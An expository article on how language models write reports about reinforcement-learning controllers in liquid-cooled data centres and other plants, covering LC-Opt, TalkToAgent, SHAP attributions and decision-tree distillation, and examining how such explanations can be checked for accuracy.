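# Language-model explanations of reinforcement-learning controllers in industrial plants, and how to check them

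## What do automatic controllers do in a cooling plant, and why explain them?

Automatic controllers run much of the equipment in an industrial plant. They are software that reads measurements, such as temperatures and flow rates, and sets pumps, valves and fans in response. Most follow rules that an engineer wrote. In the 2020s the operators of a few plants, several of them data centres, gave part of this work to controllers trained by reinforcement learning. This method adjusts software, by trial or from records of past operation, until its actions earn more of a numerical reward. Such a controller may contain thousands of tuned numbers and no written rule that an operator could look up. Researchers have therefore started to use large language models, the kind of system behind chatbots, to write reports on what a controller did, why, and with what effect. To judge such a report, a reader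 needs to know something about the plant, starting with where the heat goes.

### From the chip to the outside air

Frontier, a supercomputer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee, draws 7.4 megawatts when idle and 27.4 at its peak, and its cooling water carries away nearly all of that as heat. Engineers there built a digital twin of the machine, a simulation for trying changes without touching the equipment. *A Digital Twin Framework for Liquid-cooled Supercomputers as Demonstrated at Exascale* (2024) describes both the twin and the real cooling system, which has three loops of liquid.

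In the first loop, coolant flows through metal plates that sit on the processors. The servers are mounted on trays called blades, with 64 blades to a rack. The warmed coolant returns to a coolant distribution unit, or CDU, which holds a pump and a heat exchanger. Frontier has 25 CDUs for 74 racks. The exchanger passes heat to a second loop without mixing the two liquids. The second loop, which flows at 5,000 to 6,000 gallons a minute, carries the heat across the building, and a third takes it to five cooling towers. Fans in the towers drive air past the water, and some of the water evaporates, which cools the rest. Evaporation cannot cool the water below the wet-bulb temperature, which depends on the temperature and humidity of the outside air, so the towers can't cool the water as much on a hot, humid day.

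| Place | What sensors record | What a controller can set |
|---|---|---|
| CDU | Flow, supply and return temperatures, pump speed and power, every 15 seconds | Pump speed; coolant supply temperature, by way of a valve on the building's water |
| Second loop | Flow every 2 minutes, temperatures every 1 to 10 minutes, pump power every 10 minutes | Pump speed; how many pumps and exchangers run |
| Tower loop | The same water measurements; outdoor wet-bulb temperature every minute | Pump speed; how many towers run; temperature of the water leaving them |

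A stream of coolant removes heat at the rate H = ρ · Q · ΔT · c, where ρ is the liquid's density, Q its volume flow, ΔT its rise in temperature and c its specific heat capacity. Ten kilograms of water a second, warming by 5 °C, remove about 210 kilowatts, and so do twenty kilograms a second warming by 2.5 °C. A controller can therefore remove the same heat with more flow or with a larger temperature rise, and the choice shifts electricity use between pumps and tower fans. Choices like this make up much of what a report on a cooling controller has to explain.

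### Setpoints, control loops and logs

A setpoint is the target value that a controller gives to equipment, for example a coolant supply temperature of 29 °C. The deviation is the measured value minus the setpoint: coolant at 31 °C has a deviation of +2 °C. A control loop measures, compares, adjusts the equipment and repeats. The commonest kind, the PID controller (proportional, integral, derivative), computes its command u from the deviation e:

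u = K₁·e + K₂·∫e dt + K₃·de/dt

The three terms of a PID controller respond to the current deviation, the accumulated past deviation and the deviation's rate of change. An engineer tunes the constant for each term. On Frontier, PID controllers adjust the speed of the CDU pumps to maintain a pressure difference, and adjust a valve to maintain the supply temperature.

Supervisory control is a layer above such loops that chooses their setpoints. The loops take time to reach a setpoint and sometimes fail to, for example when a valve is already fully open. The plant's time-stamped log must therefore record the setpoint, the command and the measurement separately. A report that presents a setpoint as a measured temperature is wrong, even if it copies the number correctly from the log.

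Under rule-based control, every choice follows from a written rule, such as starting another pump when the running pumps pass a certain speed. An engineer who wonders why a second pump came on can look up the rule that started it.

Reinforcement learning replaces the written conditions with a policy, a function that turns an observation (the measurements at one step) into an action (the values that the controller outputs). After each action, the training program computes a reward rₜ, and training searches for the policy with the highest expected total, E[Σ γᵗ rₜ]. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. An engineer still writes the reward, so the controller's aim is readable, but its rule for choosing actions is encoded in the weights of a neural network.

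### LC-Opt and its two controllers

*LC-Opt* (Naug, Guillen and colleagues, 2025), from Hewlett Packard Enterprise and Oak Ridge, is the fullest public example of a learned cooling controller with language-model reports. It turns the Frontier twin into a test bed for learned control. Its model gives each cabinet its own CDU, whereas a real Frontier CDU generally serves three racks. It also adds three coolant branches to each cabinet, each serving a group of blades through its own valve.

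The cabinet controller takes in the temperature and heat load of each of the three blade groups. It outputs a coolant supply temperature setpoint, a pump flow rate and three valve openings. The valve openings must add up to 1 because they divide a single stream, so a larger share for one branch means a smaller share for at least one other. An explanation of one valve is therefore incomplete if it leaves out the other two.

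The tower controller takes in the power draw of each tower cell (a section with its own fan), the temperature of the water coming back from the towers, and the outdoor wet-bulb temperature. It raises or lowers the setpoint for that water by a step. Training rewarded the cabinet controller for low blade temperatures and the tower controller for low power use.

Both policies are small by the standards of modern AI. Even so, the cabinet policy has 9,606 trainable parameters, too many for anyone to read it like a rule, though its training settings give some hints about its behavior. Naug and colleagues trained it with a discount factor of 0.80, compared with 0.95 for the towers, so a reward ten steps ahead counted for about a tenth of its full value in the cabinet and about 60% at the towers. An explanation that credits the cabinet controller with long-range planning therefore deserves some suspicion.

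All the performance figures come from simulation. In a plant with five cabinets and two towers, the learned controllers kept blade temperatures between 20 and 40 °C 95.63% of the time, compared with 76.92% for the rule-based baseline. Average tower power fell 13%, from 237.3 to 206.5 kilowatts. Naug and colleagues then ran the learned policy on larger simulated plants it had never trained on.

| Simulated plant | Time in range, rules | Time in range, learned | Tower power, rules (kW) | Tower power, learned (kW) |
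|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 cabinets, 2 towers | 76.92% | 95.63% | 237.3 | 206.5 |
| 10 cabinets, 2 towers | 71.92% | 96.28% | 390.3 | 388.8 |
| 15 cabinets, 2 towers | 68.24% | 86.19% | 548.6 | 560.7 |
| 20 cabinets, 3 towers | 75.31% | 94.07% | 922.7 | 871.3 |
| 25 cabinets, 4 towers | 83.08% | 92.61% | 1,381.9 | 1,109.8 |

The learned controllers improved temperature control at every size, but their power savings almost vanished with ten cabinets, and with fifteen they used more tower power than the rules did. The result also depends on design. A learned cabinet controller without the branch valves, working beside rule-based towers, stayed in range only 64.91% of the time, worse than the baseline. When the team trained the full design with soft actor-critic instead of proximal policy optimization as the learning algorithm, it stayed in range 84.33% of the time and used 225.3 kilowatts of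 tower power.

The figures may not fully carry over to a real plant, for two further reasons. First, the baseline is the team's own adaptation of Guideline 36 from ASHRAE, the American society of heating and cooling engineers. It raises the coolant setpoint in small steps while servers stay cool and lowers it when they run hot. ASHRAE did not write the guideline for data centres, and a plant with well-tuned rules might leave less to gain. Second, the twin may be inaccurate. When the Oak Ridge engineers replayed about 24 hours of real data through their original model, its estimate of overall energy efficiency came within 1.4% of the real one, but the supply temperature at the CDUs, which is one of the things the cabinet controller sets, swung more than it does in the actual plant.

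Naug and colleagues have planned, but not yet carried out, three steps toward using the controller in a live plant. They would first test it on a small physical rig. It would then run in "shadow mode", computing actions from live data while the existing system stays in charge. Finally, it would control a non-critical part of the plant under supervision.

### Learned controllers in real plants

In 2016 Google reported that it and its AI laboratory DeepMind had cut data-centre cooling energy by 40% using a neural network's recommendations. Other researchers later criticised the figure for lacking peer review and reproducibility, according to *Digital Twin-Based Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* (2026). It is also unclear whether the system counts as reinforcement learning. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) does not list it as such, for lack of a public primary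 source, and instead cites live experiments from 2022 on cooling two commercial buildings. In those experiments, a learned controller chose twelve setpoints and which equipment to switch on or off. Its reward was the negative of the energy used in each five-minute step.

Meta has used reinforcement learning for cooling at the largest scale. Its *Simulator-based reinforcement learning for data center cooling optimization* (2024) reports that since 2021 the company has used reinforcement learning, trained in a simulator, to set how much air its cooling systems supply. A pilot cut the supply fans' energy use by 20% on average and water use by 4%. In August 2026, Meta's *Closed Loop Cooling Explained* (2026) added that the company had extended the approach to the air-cooled data centres in its fleet. That statement does not cover most of its newest AI data centres, which use liquid cooling.

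*Data Center Cooling System Optimization Using Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Zhan, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes the best-documented case, a commercial data centre in China. The team trained a policy on the plant's historical records, without a simulator, and let it control the air-cooling units in two server rooms for more than 2,000 hours during 2024. The policy observes about 80 sensor values, collected every two to five minutes, and sets the fan speed and valve opening of each of eleven units. The reward penalises the cube of fan speed, valve opening, and temperatures above their limits. The operator at first let the team control only four of the eleven units, then six, and then all of them once the results had remained good.

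The learned policy improved cooling efficiency by 14 to 21% over the existing PID controllers at similar server loads, and the team saw no breach of temperature limits. The efficiency measure is the energy used by the air-cooling units divided by the energy used by the servers. It leaves out the chillers and towers that supply the cold water, so the saving for the whole cooling plant could be smaller.

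Outside data centres, Yokogawa (2025), a Japanese maker of control systems, announced that several learned controllers now directly run acid gas removal at Aramco's Fadhili gas plant in Saudi Arabia. This process strips out unwanted gases with a solvent called amine. In early results, the plant used 10 to 15% less amine and steam and around 5% less power, and operators intervened manually far less often. Yokogawa was still evaluating the system in detail when it made the announcement. It had trained the controllers in a simulator and kept the existing control system's safety functions in place.

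These figures come from real plants, but they were reported by the companies and teams that built the controllers, and none is for a liquid-cooled hall like the one in LC-Opt. The review *Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers* (September 2026) concludes that evidence from deployment lags behind the algorithms.

Operators are also wary of giving AI control. In Uptime Institute's *Global Data Center Survey 2026* (2026), 31% of respondents would let a suitably trained AI system control equipment settings such as cooling setpoints, down from 35% a year earlier, while 71% would let one analyse sensor data and alarms. The survey did not specify the type of AI, but a language model that only writes about a controller seems closer to the use that operators accept more readily. They may accept it a little too readily, because a report that leads an operator not to step in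 affects the plant just as a setpoint does.

### What operators need a report for

At a shift handover, the incoming operator needs to know the state of the plant, what changed in the past few hours and what remains unresolved. Most of this is description, for which a plain, accurate summary of the log would be enough.

Deciding whether to override a controller is harder. Suppose it cuts the coolant flow to a branch whose blades are warm. This may be a fault, or a sensible response to a falling heat load that the operator has not noticed. The operator needs to know the reason and may have only minutes to decide. Operators may also have little practice where manual intervention has become rare, as at Fadhili. Uptime Institute's *Preventing skill decay as AI use expands* (2026) raises a related concern about how the growing role of AI tools in operating decisions will affect staff performance.

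Incident investigators need to establish a chain of causes. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *DCoPilot*, cite a case from October 2023, when a manual misconfiguration of the chilled-water system during a planned upgrade overheated an Equinix data centre in Singapore and disrupted banking services. If a learned controller had been running there, investigators would have had to separate the human error from the controller's response to it. The engineers whom the Oak Ridge team interviewed for *A Digital Twin Framework for Liquid-cooled Supercomputers as Demonstrated at Exascale* had a similar need. They named understanding past temperature problems as one use for a digital twin.

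These uses call for both descriptions and causal claims, which a fluent report can easily mix up. In an invented example from an LC-Opt cabinet, "The controller raised the coolant setpoint from 27 to 29 °C at 14:05" is a description, and anyone with the log can confirm it. "The controller raised the setpoint because the blades were cool" is a causal claim. The log can show that the blades were cool and that the setpoint rose, but the policy might have given the same output with hotter blades, in response to a drop in heat load. Checking this requires running the policy again with different blade temperatures and the same heat loads. "The higher setpoint saved tower power" is a causal claim about the plant, and checking it requires a comparison with the power the towers would have drawn at 27 °C.

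Written rules make the first sort of causal claim easier to check, because the condition for each action can be read directly, but checking still takes work. On Frontier, a disturbance at one CDU moves that unit's valve, which changes conditions in the second loop and can, after a delay, change the number of towers in service. By then the log contains many other entries, and the one just before the change may be unrelated to it.

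## How does a language model produce a report on a controller?

A language model works only from its prompt and its training, so an ordinary program must first write the relevant plant data into the prompt. In most systems, the program selects a period of time, converts the raw numbers into named quantities, and adds facts about the plant and any evidence about why the controller acted. It then prompts the model and formats the answer. Systems differ most in the evidence they supply about the controller's decision, and that evidence determines which causal claims a report can support.

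### From the log to the prompt

To explain one action, the program may need only one observation and the action that followed. A shift handover report needs hours of data, which is more than a prompt can usefully hold. At one reading every 15 seconds, the five quantities that Frontier records at each of its 25 CDUs produce 240,000 values in eight hours. The program has to reduce these to averages, extremes and a list of changes, which can lose detail. For example, a one-minute temperature spike is only 4 of a sensor's 1,920 readings in a shift and barely moves the average.

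Names and units come next. A controller exchanges bare lists of numbers with the plant, and only the order of the list shows what each number means. One of the examples that Naug and colleagues publish with LC-Opt has six observed values and five action values for one cabinet:

| Raw values | Named quantity |
|---|---|
| 315.45, 314.04, 311.25 | Blade temperatures in branches 1 to 3: 42.3, 40.9 and 38.1 °C |
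| 46806.57, 46806.57, 31632.4 | Heat loads of the same branches: 46.8, 46.8 and 31.6 kW |
| 0.24, 0.35, 0.41 | Shares of the coolant flow, set by the valves |
| 40.95 | Coolant supply temperature setpoint, °C |
| 24.66 | Coolant flow, kg/s |

Converting kelvin to Celsius is easy, but other conversions leave more room for error. The neural network's own outputs for setpoint and flow lie between −1 and 1, a scale that suits training, and the program must stretch them back to physical values:

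value = low + (output + 1)/2 × (high − low)

If the permitted range were 20 to 40 °C, an output of 0.5 would mean 35 °C. The flow is harder to convert. Naug and colleagues give it in kilograms per second in some sample explanations, but they describe the simulator's input as a scaled pump speed. When they measure how closely a decision tree imitates the policy, they give the error for this control in psi, a unit of pressure. A wrong label at this stage would put the same mistake into every report, and the language model would be unlikely to detect it.

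Some systems also turn numbers into levels such as "low" or "high". These are easy to read, but a small difference can change the label. In LC-Opt's sample explanations, a coolant setpoint of 27.09 °C counts as low and one of 27.29 °C as medium. *Textual Explanations and Their Evaluations for Reinforcement Learning Policy* (Terra, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) sets the boundaries with a decision tree, a chain of threshold tests that a program fits to data. It fits a separate tree for each input, so the boundaries fall where the controller's action tends to change.

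The prompt also needs facts that no sensor records, such as the layout of the loops, the limits and the goals. Two of the blade temperatures in the table are above LC-Opt's 40 °C limit, but a model can recognise this only if the prompt contains the limit. A simulator's configuration files contain such facts. In real buildings, they are spread across cryptic sensor names, manuals and maintenance logs, according to *Large Language Models for HVAC Operations in Building Energy Systems* (Neubauer, Hong and colleagues, 2026), a review of 66 studies on heating, ventilation and air conditioning. Early systems in the review relied on the prompt alone or on extra training. Many newer ones search documents and databases while they run, which makes an answer easier to trace to its source but adds new ways to fail, such as missing the relevant page.

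The program then combines this material with the task in a prompt. Kim, Chen and colleagues (2025) print in full the prompts for *TalkToAgent*, their system for answering questions about learned controllers. The explanation prompt has slots for the user's question, a description of the analysis tool, a guide to reading its plots, and a description of the plant and its settings. It limits the answer's length and instructs the model to relate the results to how inputs affect outputs in the plant. That instruction makes answers more useful to an engineer, but it also requires physical interpretation that the tool's numbers may not contain.

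Operators seem to want less detail than developers offer. In *Explaining Process Control Optimisation Recommendations via GradientSHAP and Implicit Differentiation*, Darm, Alpturk and colleagues (2026) showed three experts explanations that a language model had written of an optimiser's settings for an ore-grinding machine. The experts skipped to the recommendation and preferred "165 bar" to "166.8 bar". Rounding makes a report harder to match to the log, though, so the program should store the exact values alongside the text.

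### Reports from an observation and an action

In the simplest design, the model receives only the controller's observations and actions. Naug and colleagues describe this as the input for their longer sample reports, which cover a simulated plant with five cabinets. They asked two small open models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B, for reports at different levels of detail.

| Report | Time to write | Contents |
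|---|---|---|
| Short (Qwen) | 1.11 s | What changed; effect on temperature and energy |
| Detailed (Llama) | 4.77 s | Summary, temperature stability, reasons for actions, efficiency, recommendations |
| Detailed (Qwen) | 4.91 s | The same headings |
| Very detailed (Qwen) | 13.49 s | Further headings on workload, history, weather and individual components |
| Very detailed (Llama) | 15.25 s | Much the same, in about 1,500 words |

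The speed is adequate. Even 15 seconds is short compared with the two to five minutes between adjustments under LC-Opt's rule-based baseline.

A model given an observation and an action can restate values, compare them with one another or with limits in the prompt, and do arithmetic. In the cabinet example above, it can correctly report that branch 3 received the largest share of the coolant, but it has to guess why. If the hottest branch gets the most coolant, the model will tend to give the temperature as the reason, because a sensible controller would behave that way. The guess may well be right, but nothing in the prompt confirms it.

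Hewlett Packard Enterprise's *LLM Explanation and Guidance Evaluation*, part of LC-Opt's documentation, lists "plausible reasoning for the control decisions" among the abilities its examples should show. This design can deliver little more than plausible reasoning. Neubauer and colleagues argue that plausibility is an inadequate test for such equipment, whose operation must obey physics and affects safety.

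A report's headings can make the model's guessing worse. Both very detailed reports have a heading for historical context, which data from a single step cannot provide. Under it, Llama's report describes consistent, reliable operation "over the past several months", though the plant was a simulation. Both also have a heading for weather. The tower controller observes the outdoor wet-bulb temperature, so the prompt may have contained one weather reading, but neither published excerpt quotes it. Llama's report states that the weather was not directly influencing the tower's action. One reading could not establish that, and a decision tree that Naug and colleagues trained to imitate the tower policy is some evidence against it, because the tree's first splits were mostly on wet-bulb temperature. The prompt should leave out headings that have no data behind them, or let the model write "no data"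 under them.

The detailed reports also include a stability score of 0.634, an efficiency score of about 0.617 and a temperature goal for each cabinet. None of these is an observation or an action as defined in LC-Opt, so the prompt probably also contained some calculated values. The reports don't show how to calculate either score, so an operator can't judge whether 0.634 is good.

Both models are small by the standards of 2026. A stronger model would probably make fewer arithmetic errors and might not invent a history. But it still could not determine from a single observation and action which inputs influenced the policy's output, because many different policies would produce the same action from that observation.

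Naug and colleagues also propose a larger system that writes reports among other tasks. It consists of software agents, which are programs that have separate tasks and exchange messages over a shared channel. A sensor agent reads the digital twin, and a control agent chooses actions with the help of a language model distilled from the learned policy. Maintenance agents look for faults, and a user-interface agent explains actions and displays trends. According to Hewlett Packard Enterprise's *Agentic LLM-Based Digital Twin for Liquid Cooling*, language models support the agents that reason, plan and make control decisions, while conventional software handles monitoring and connections to equipment.

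The design also includes a "Math Toolbox" with validated models of the cooling system, which agents can use for calculations and confidence intervals. Agents could in principle use it to calculate power savings instead of guessing them. They may not have used it for the sample reports, since Naug and colleagues describe the input to those reports as observations and actions.

*Carbon-Aware RL-LLM Control for Energy-Efficient Liquid-Cooled HPC Data Centers*, by Naug, Ghorbanpour and colleagues, describes a follow-up project that expands the system to eight agents and combines a learned controller with a language model. In its tests on the Frontier twin, this combination had the lowest average blade temperature, 28.29 °C, and the lowest carbon emissions, 11.1 kilograms an hour. The abstract calls the system explainable and reports results for temperature, emissions and stability, but it includes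 no measure of whether the explanations are accurate.

### Adding attributions

An attribution is direct evidence about the policy because a program obtains it by running or analysing the policy. The recurring method in this field is SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations), which divides the difference between the policy's actual output and a baseline output among the inputs.

Take an invented policy with two inputs, blade temperature and heat load, and one output, the coolant setpoint. Both inputs are now above their typical values. The program runs the policy on all four combinations of typical and actual values:

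| Blade temperature | Heat load | Setpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Typical | Typical | 30 °C |
| Actual | Typical | 29 °C |
| Typical | Actual | 28 °C |
| Actual | Actual | 25 °C |

The actual setpoint is 5 °C below the baseline. Switching the temperature to its actual value lowers the setpoint by 1 °C if done before switching the heat load, and by 3 °C if done after. SHAP averages over both orders, so temperature gets −2 °C. Heat load gets −3 °C, the average of −2 °C and −4 °C. These add up to the full −5 °C.

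With n inputs, the attribution of input i is

φᵢ = Σ [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

where the sum runs over every set S of the other inputs, |S| is the number of inputs in the set, and v(S) is the output when the inputs in S have their actual values and the rest have baseline values. LC-Opt's cabinet policy has six inputs, so a program could compute exact attributions against one baseline with 64 runs of a small network.

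The number of combinations doubles with each extra input, so larger policies need a shortcut. TalkToAgent uses one called DeepSHAP. For each simple piece of the network, DeepSHAP calculates a multiplier by dividing an input's contribution by that input's distance from its average. It combines these multipliers layer by layer, much as the chain rule in calculus combines derivatives, then multiplies the result for each original input by that input's distance from its average.

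Engineers have used SHAP on learned plant controllers without any language model. *Trustworthy and Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning for Safe and Energy-Efficient Process Control* (2025) applies it to a controller for industrial compressed air. Averaging the attributions over many decisions shows which inputs, such as pressure or the forecast, matter most. Scatter plots show how an input's attribution changes with its value, so an engineer can check whether the response makes physical sense. For a single decision, a waterfall plot adds up the inputs' contributions. A language model reporting on one action would put the waterfall plot into words.

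Given the attributions from the invented example, a language model can correctly write that, compared with typical conditions, the high heat load lowered the setpoint by 3 °C and the warm blades lowered it by 2 °C. But suppose the operator asks why the setpoint has fallen since 14:00, when it was 28 °C and the heat load was already at its present level. The right baseline is then the state at 14:00. Only the blade temperature has changed since then, so it accounts for the whole fall of 3 °C. Both answers describe the same policy and the same action, so a report that omits the baseline can mislead even if every number in it is correct.

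The baseline can also create combinations of inputs that never occur. For example, it may be physically impossible for blades to stay at a typical temperature for long under a very high heat load, and the policy's output for that case may mean little if training never included it.

Since LC-Opt's valve shares sum to 1, each input's attributions across the three valves must sum to zero. If a higher temperature in branch 1 raises that branch's share by 0.09, it must lower the other two shares by a total of 0.09. A report on the cabinet could use this to explain why a branch received less coolant when nothing about that branch had changed.

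Attributions cannot show whether the lower setpoint protected the blades or how much extra power the tower used, because both depend on how the plant responds. They also don't give the purpose of the change. A language model that turns "heat load, −3 °C" into "the controller lowered the setpoint to prevent overheating" has added the purpose from its general knowledge of cooling.

### Tools that the model calls on request

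TalkToAgent lets a language model choose among several kinds of evidence to suit the question. Kim and colleagues tested it on a simulation of four connected water tanks. Two pumps supply the water, which drains from two upper tanks into two lower ones. A learned controller sets the pump voltages every 20 seconds to keep the lower tanks at their target levels. Because the pumped water divides among the tanks, correcting one level can disturb the other.

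TalkToAgent has five agents, all of them GPT-4.1 by default but with different instructions:

- The coordinator picks an analysis tool for the question and fills in details such as the time. If no tool fits, it should return an error.
- The coder writes any new program code that the analysis needs.
- The evaluator checks whether a new control rule behaved as the user asked.
- The debugger suggests corrections when code fails or the evaluator rejects it.
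- The explainer turns the tool's output into a short answer.

The coordinator calls DeepSHAP to answer questions about which measurements mattered. In one example, the deviation in lower tank 2 contributed +5.8 to the action for pump 1, and the deviation in lower tank 1 contributed −1.35 to the action for pump 2. So each pump responded most to the lower tank with the other number, which an operator might not expect.

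For questions about what the controller is trying to achieve, a second tool splits up the expected future reward. The reward at each step is

r = −[100(h₁ − s₁)² + 100(h₂ − s₂)² + ‖u − u₋₁‖²]

where h₁ and h₂ are the lower tank levels, s₁ and s₂ their setpoints, and u and u₋₁ the present and previous pump settings, all on a common scale. Suppose the level errors are 0.1 and 0.2 and the last term is 0.25. The reward is then −(1 + 4 + 0.25) = −5.25, and tank 2 accounts for most of the penalty. The coder rewrites the reward program so that it returns the three parts separately. A simulation then runs the controller forward, and the tool adds up the parts over time:

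Q(s, a) = E[Σₖ Σₜ γᵗ rₜ,ₖ]

Here Q is the expected total reward after action a in state s, k labels the part of the reward, t counts the steps, and the discount factor γ is 0.9. A plot of the separate terms shows which penalties the controller's actions reduce, and when. For the action at 4,000 seconds, the explainer reported that the controller would first reduce the error in tank 2 and then reduce both errors. This forecast comes from a simulator, so its accuracy depends on the simulator's, and a plant without a simulator could not use this tool.

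The remaining tools answer "what if" and "why not" questions by simulating an alternative:

- An action query fixes the pump voltages for a period, for example at 2.5 and 7.5 from 4,000 to 4,200 seconds.
- A behaviour query asks for a style such as "more conservative". The coordinator translates this into a number α, and the program computes each new action as the previous new action plus α times the gap to the controller's original action. If the original voltage jumps from 4 to 8, then α = 0.3 gives 5.2 followed by 6.0, and an aggressive α = 1.5 gives 10 followed by 7.
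- A policy query replaces the controller for a while with a rule that the user describes, such as switching each pump between a high and a low voltage. The coder writes the rule as a program.

These simulations support claims about consequences, for example that the alternative would have tracked the target levels less well. They don't establish that the controller chose its action for that reason, since the policy network computes an action directly from the observation without simulating these alternatives.

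### What the TalkToAgent tests measured

Kim and colleagues first tested whether the coordinator picked the right tool. They wrote 90 questions (10 policy queries and 20 of each other kind) and ran the test ten times. Some prompts included a few solved examples, and others only described the tools.

| Model | With examples | Descriptions only |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 97.5% | 96.6% |
| GPT-4o | 96.6% | 95.7% |
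| GPT-4.1-mini | 93.3% | 91.8% |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 88.7% | 85.0% |

GPT-4.1 also filled in the details correctly every time. Most errors concerned behaviour queries such as "keep the same action", which another tool could also have answered, so the scores may slightly understate how often a user would get a suitable analysis. However, the team wrote the questions with its own tools in mind, and operators may ask less tidy ones.

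The second test covered policy queries, which require the coder to write a working program. The team ran ten of these queries seven times each, allowing up to ten attempts per run, with GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o, and with and without the debugger. The debugger substantially reduced the number of attempts and failures. Without it, the coder often repeated the same programming error. An attempt counted as a success if the code ran and the evaluator, also a language model, did not reject the result. The test therefore partly measures agreement between two copies of the same model.

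Neither test measured whether the final explanation was true. The routing score would stay at 97.5% even if the explainer reversed the meaning of every plot. Kim and colleagues judged the explanations only by discussing a few examples, and found them accurate and intuitive.

One of their examples suggests that a stricter test would have been worthwhile. A user asks why the controller doesn't do the opposite for 200 seconds, to limit an effect in which the level of tank 1 first moves the wrong way. According to the team's account of the simulation, the opposite action immediately reduced this effect in tank 1 but worsened it in tank 2, and control was worse overall. The language model's full answer, in the supplement, correctly concludes that control suffers overall. But it says the opposite action amplified the effect and omits the improvement in tank 1, which the user had asked about and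 which made the idea reasonable.

The tools can also be wrong. Kim and colleagues found and corrected an error in their SHAP code after producing some of the published explanations. The corrected attributions differ slightly, and the team reports that its main conclusions still hold, but the explainer had written fluent text from the faulty numbers. The explainer's answers can also vary from run to run, even with the same settings, whereas the tools' results are reproducible. A plant that uses such a system would benefit from saving the tool's output with each report.

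### Giving the language model less to do

Terra and colleagues, from Ericsson and two Swedish universities, use the language model only to interpret the question. When a user asks "when will you do this action?", the model translates the question into a database query, which retrieves every logged case of that action. Conventional software then converts each measurement to a level, groups similar cases, drops the rare ones, and finds the measurements whose level is the same throughout a group. It uses a template to turn these findings into text such as "temperature is high AND flow is low". The team also tried three open language models for this last step (two sizes of DeepSeek model and Mixtral-8x7B), but the models left out some of the information and presented the findings poorly.

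This design lets a user trace every statement to logged cases and prevents the model from inventing a history or a motive, though a badly translated question could still retrieve the wrong cases. The report describes which conditions usually accompanied an action but doesn't show which of them the policy responded to, because measurements such as heat load and blade temperature tend to rise together. Dropping rare cases also makes the reports less useful to operators, who are most likely to ask about unusual actions.

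Restricting the model's role also fits the evidence from building operations. Neubauer and colleagues reviewed 66 studies and judged none ready for use in industry, three close to ready, and the other 63 suitable only for research. Four studies included a pilot, and none reported sustained use in a working building. The reviewers do consider some supervised uses worth trying soon, including answering operators' questions from documents and providing an advisory interface to a physics-based controller.

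## Does the explanation describe the controller that runs the plant?

An explanation can accurately describe one piece of software while another runs the plant. This risk is especially high when a language model comments on a separate policy, because it can't inspect that policy. To bring the explanation closer to the decision, some researchers train a more readable model to imitate the policy and then explain the imitation, which is informative only to the extent that it behaves like the original. Others let a language model choose the action itself and state its reasons. The explanation then comes from the model that controls the equipment, but the reasons it gives may not be what determined its choice.

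### Turning a policy into a decision tree

Distillation means training one model to imitate another. Naug and colleagues distilled LC-Opt's policies into decision trees and into language models. They adapted the VIPER algorithm, which runs the trained policy in the simulator and records each observation with the action the policy took. It then gives each observation a weight, draws a new data set in which observations with higher weights appear more often, and trains the imitation on that data set.

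The weight should be high where the choice of action matters. For an observation s, it is

l(s) = log π(a*|s) − minₐ log π(a|s)

where π(a|s) is the probability of action a under the policy, and a* is the action the policy prefers. Take an invented tower policy with three possible setpoint steps. If their probabilities are 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01, the weight is log(0.98/0.01), or about 4.6. If they are 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, the weight is about 0.29. The near-certain choice therefore appears about 16 times as often in the new data as the doubtful one.

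The formula measures how strongly the policy prefers its action, which may differ from how much the choice matters to the plant. For the coolant setpoint, the policy in the cabinet outputs a bell curve around its preferred value, so the least likely action is at the edge of the permitted range farthest from that value. If the width of the curve stays the same, the weight grows with the square of the distance to that edge. On the network's scale of −1 to 1, a setting of 0.9 gets 3.6 times the weight of a setting of 0. For this control, the method therefore gives more weight to extreme settings than to the middling ones that may make up much of a normal shift.

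### How closely the trees match

Naug and colleagues trained one tree for the towers and two for the cabinets. They measured the fit with R², which is 1 for a perfect copy and 0 for a model no better than always predicting the average action.

| | Tower setpoint step | Cabinet setpoint and flow | Cabinet valves |
|---|---|---|---|
| R² | 0.937 | 0.902 | 0.744 |
| Mean absolute error | 0.122 °C | 4.36 °C and 2.57 psi | 0.17, 0.28 and 0.13 of the flow |
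| Nodes | 1,695 | 1,659 | 3,985 |
| End points | 848 | 830 | 1,993 |
| Maximum depth | 17 | 17 | 28 |

(The paper prints 830 nodes and 1,659 end points for the tree in the middle column. No tree can have more end points than nodes, so the table here assumes that the two numbers changed places.)

The weighting helped in the cabinet. Without it, R² fell to 0.783 for setpoint and flow and to 0.508 for the valves. Naug and colleagues attribute the weaker valve result to the difficulty of sampling from the Dirichlet distribution, which the policy uses to produce shares that add up to 1. An equal split would give each branch 0.33 of the flow. The tree's average error on the second branch is 0.28, so it cannot reliably predict which branch gets the most coolant.

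The tree's average error of 4.36 °C on the coolant setpoint is a serious problem for reports. Suppose the controller raises the setpoint from 27 to 29 °C, and a program uses the tree to explain why. The program would compare the tree's outputs before and after the change, and both are subject to that error. If the two errors were independent and followed a bell curve, the tree would get even the direction of the change right only about 60% of the time. Errors on similar observations are probably similar, which would improve the odds. But similar observations can also reach the same leaf of the tree, in which case the tree's output stays the same and the program has no change to explain.

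An R² of 0.902 is compatible with a mean setpoint error of 4.36 °C if the policy's setpoints vary widely, because R² compares the error with that variation. The 0.902 is the average of the R² values for setpoint and flow. Flow's R² can't exceed 1, so the setpoint's must be at least 0.804. If the R² and the error come from the same data, they imply a standard deviation of almost 10 °C in the setpoint. That much variation is plausible, since the published examples include setpoints of 22.39 and 40.95 °C. The tree can probably distinguish a very cold setpoint from a very warm one, but it is too inaccurate to support a sentence about 2 °C.

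The tower tree's error of 0.122 °C looks much better, but the tower controller also changes its setpoint in small steps. The rule-based baseline raises the same setpoint by 0.1 °C at a time and lowers it by 0.3 °C. If the learned controller's steps are similar, the error is large enough that one step could be mistaken for another.

Naug and colleagues conclude that the trees match the performance of the learned policies. Their reward figures suggest otherwise:

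| | Rules | Learned policy | Tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward per tower | 360.17 | 397.39 | 370.19 |
| Reward per cabinet | 1,697.08 | 1,721.82 | 1,695.06 |

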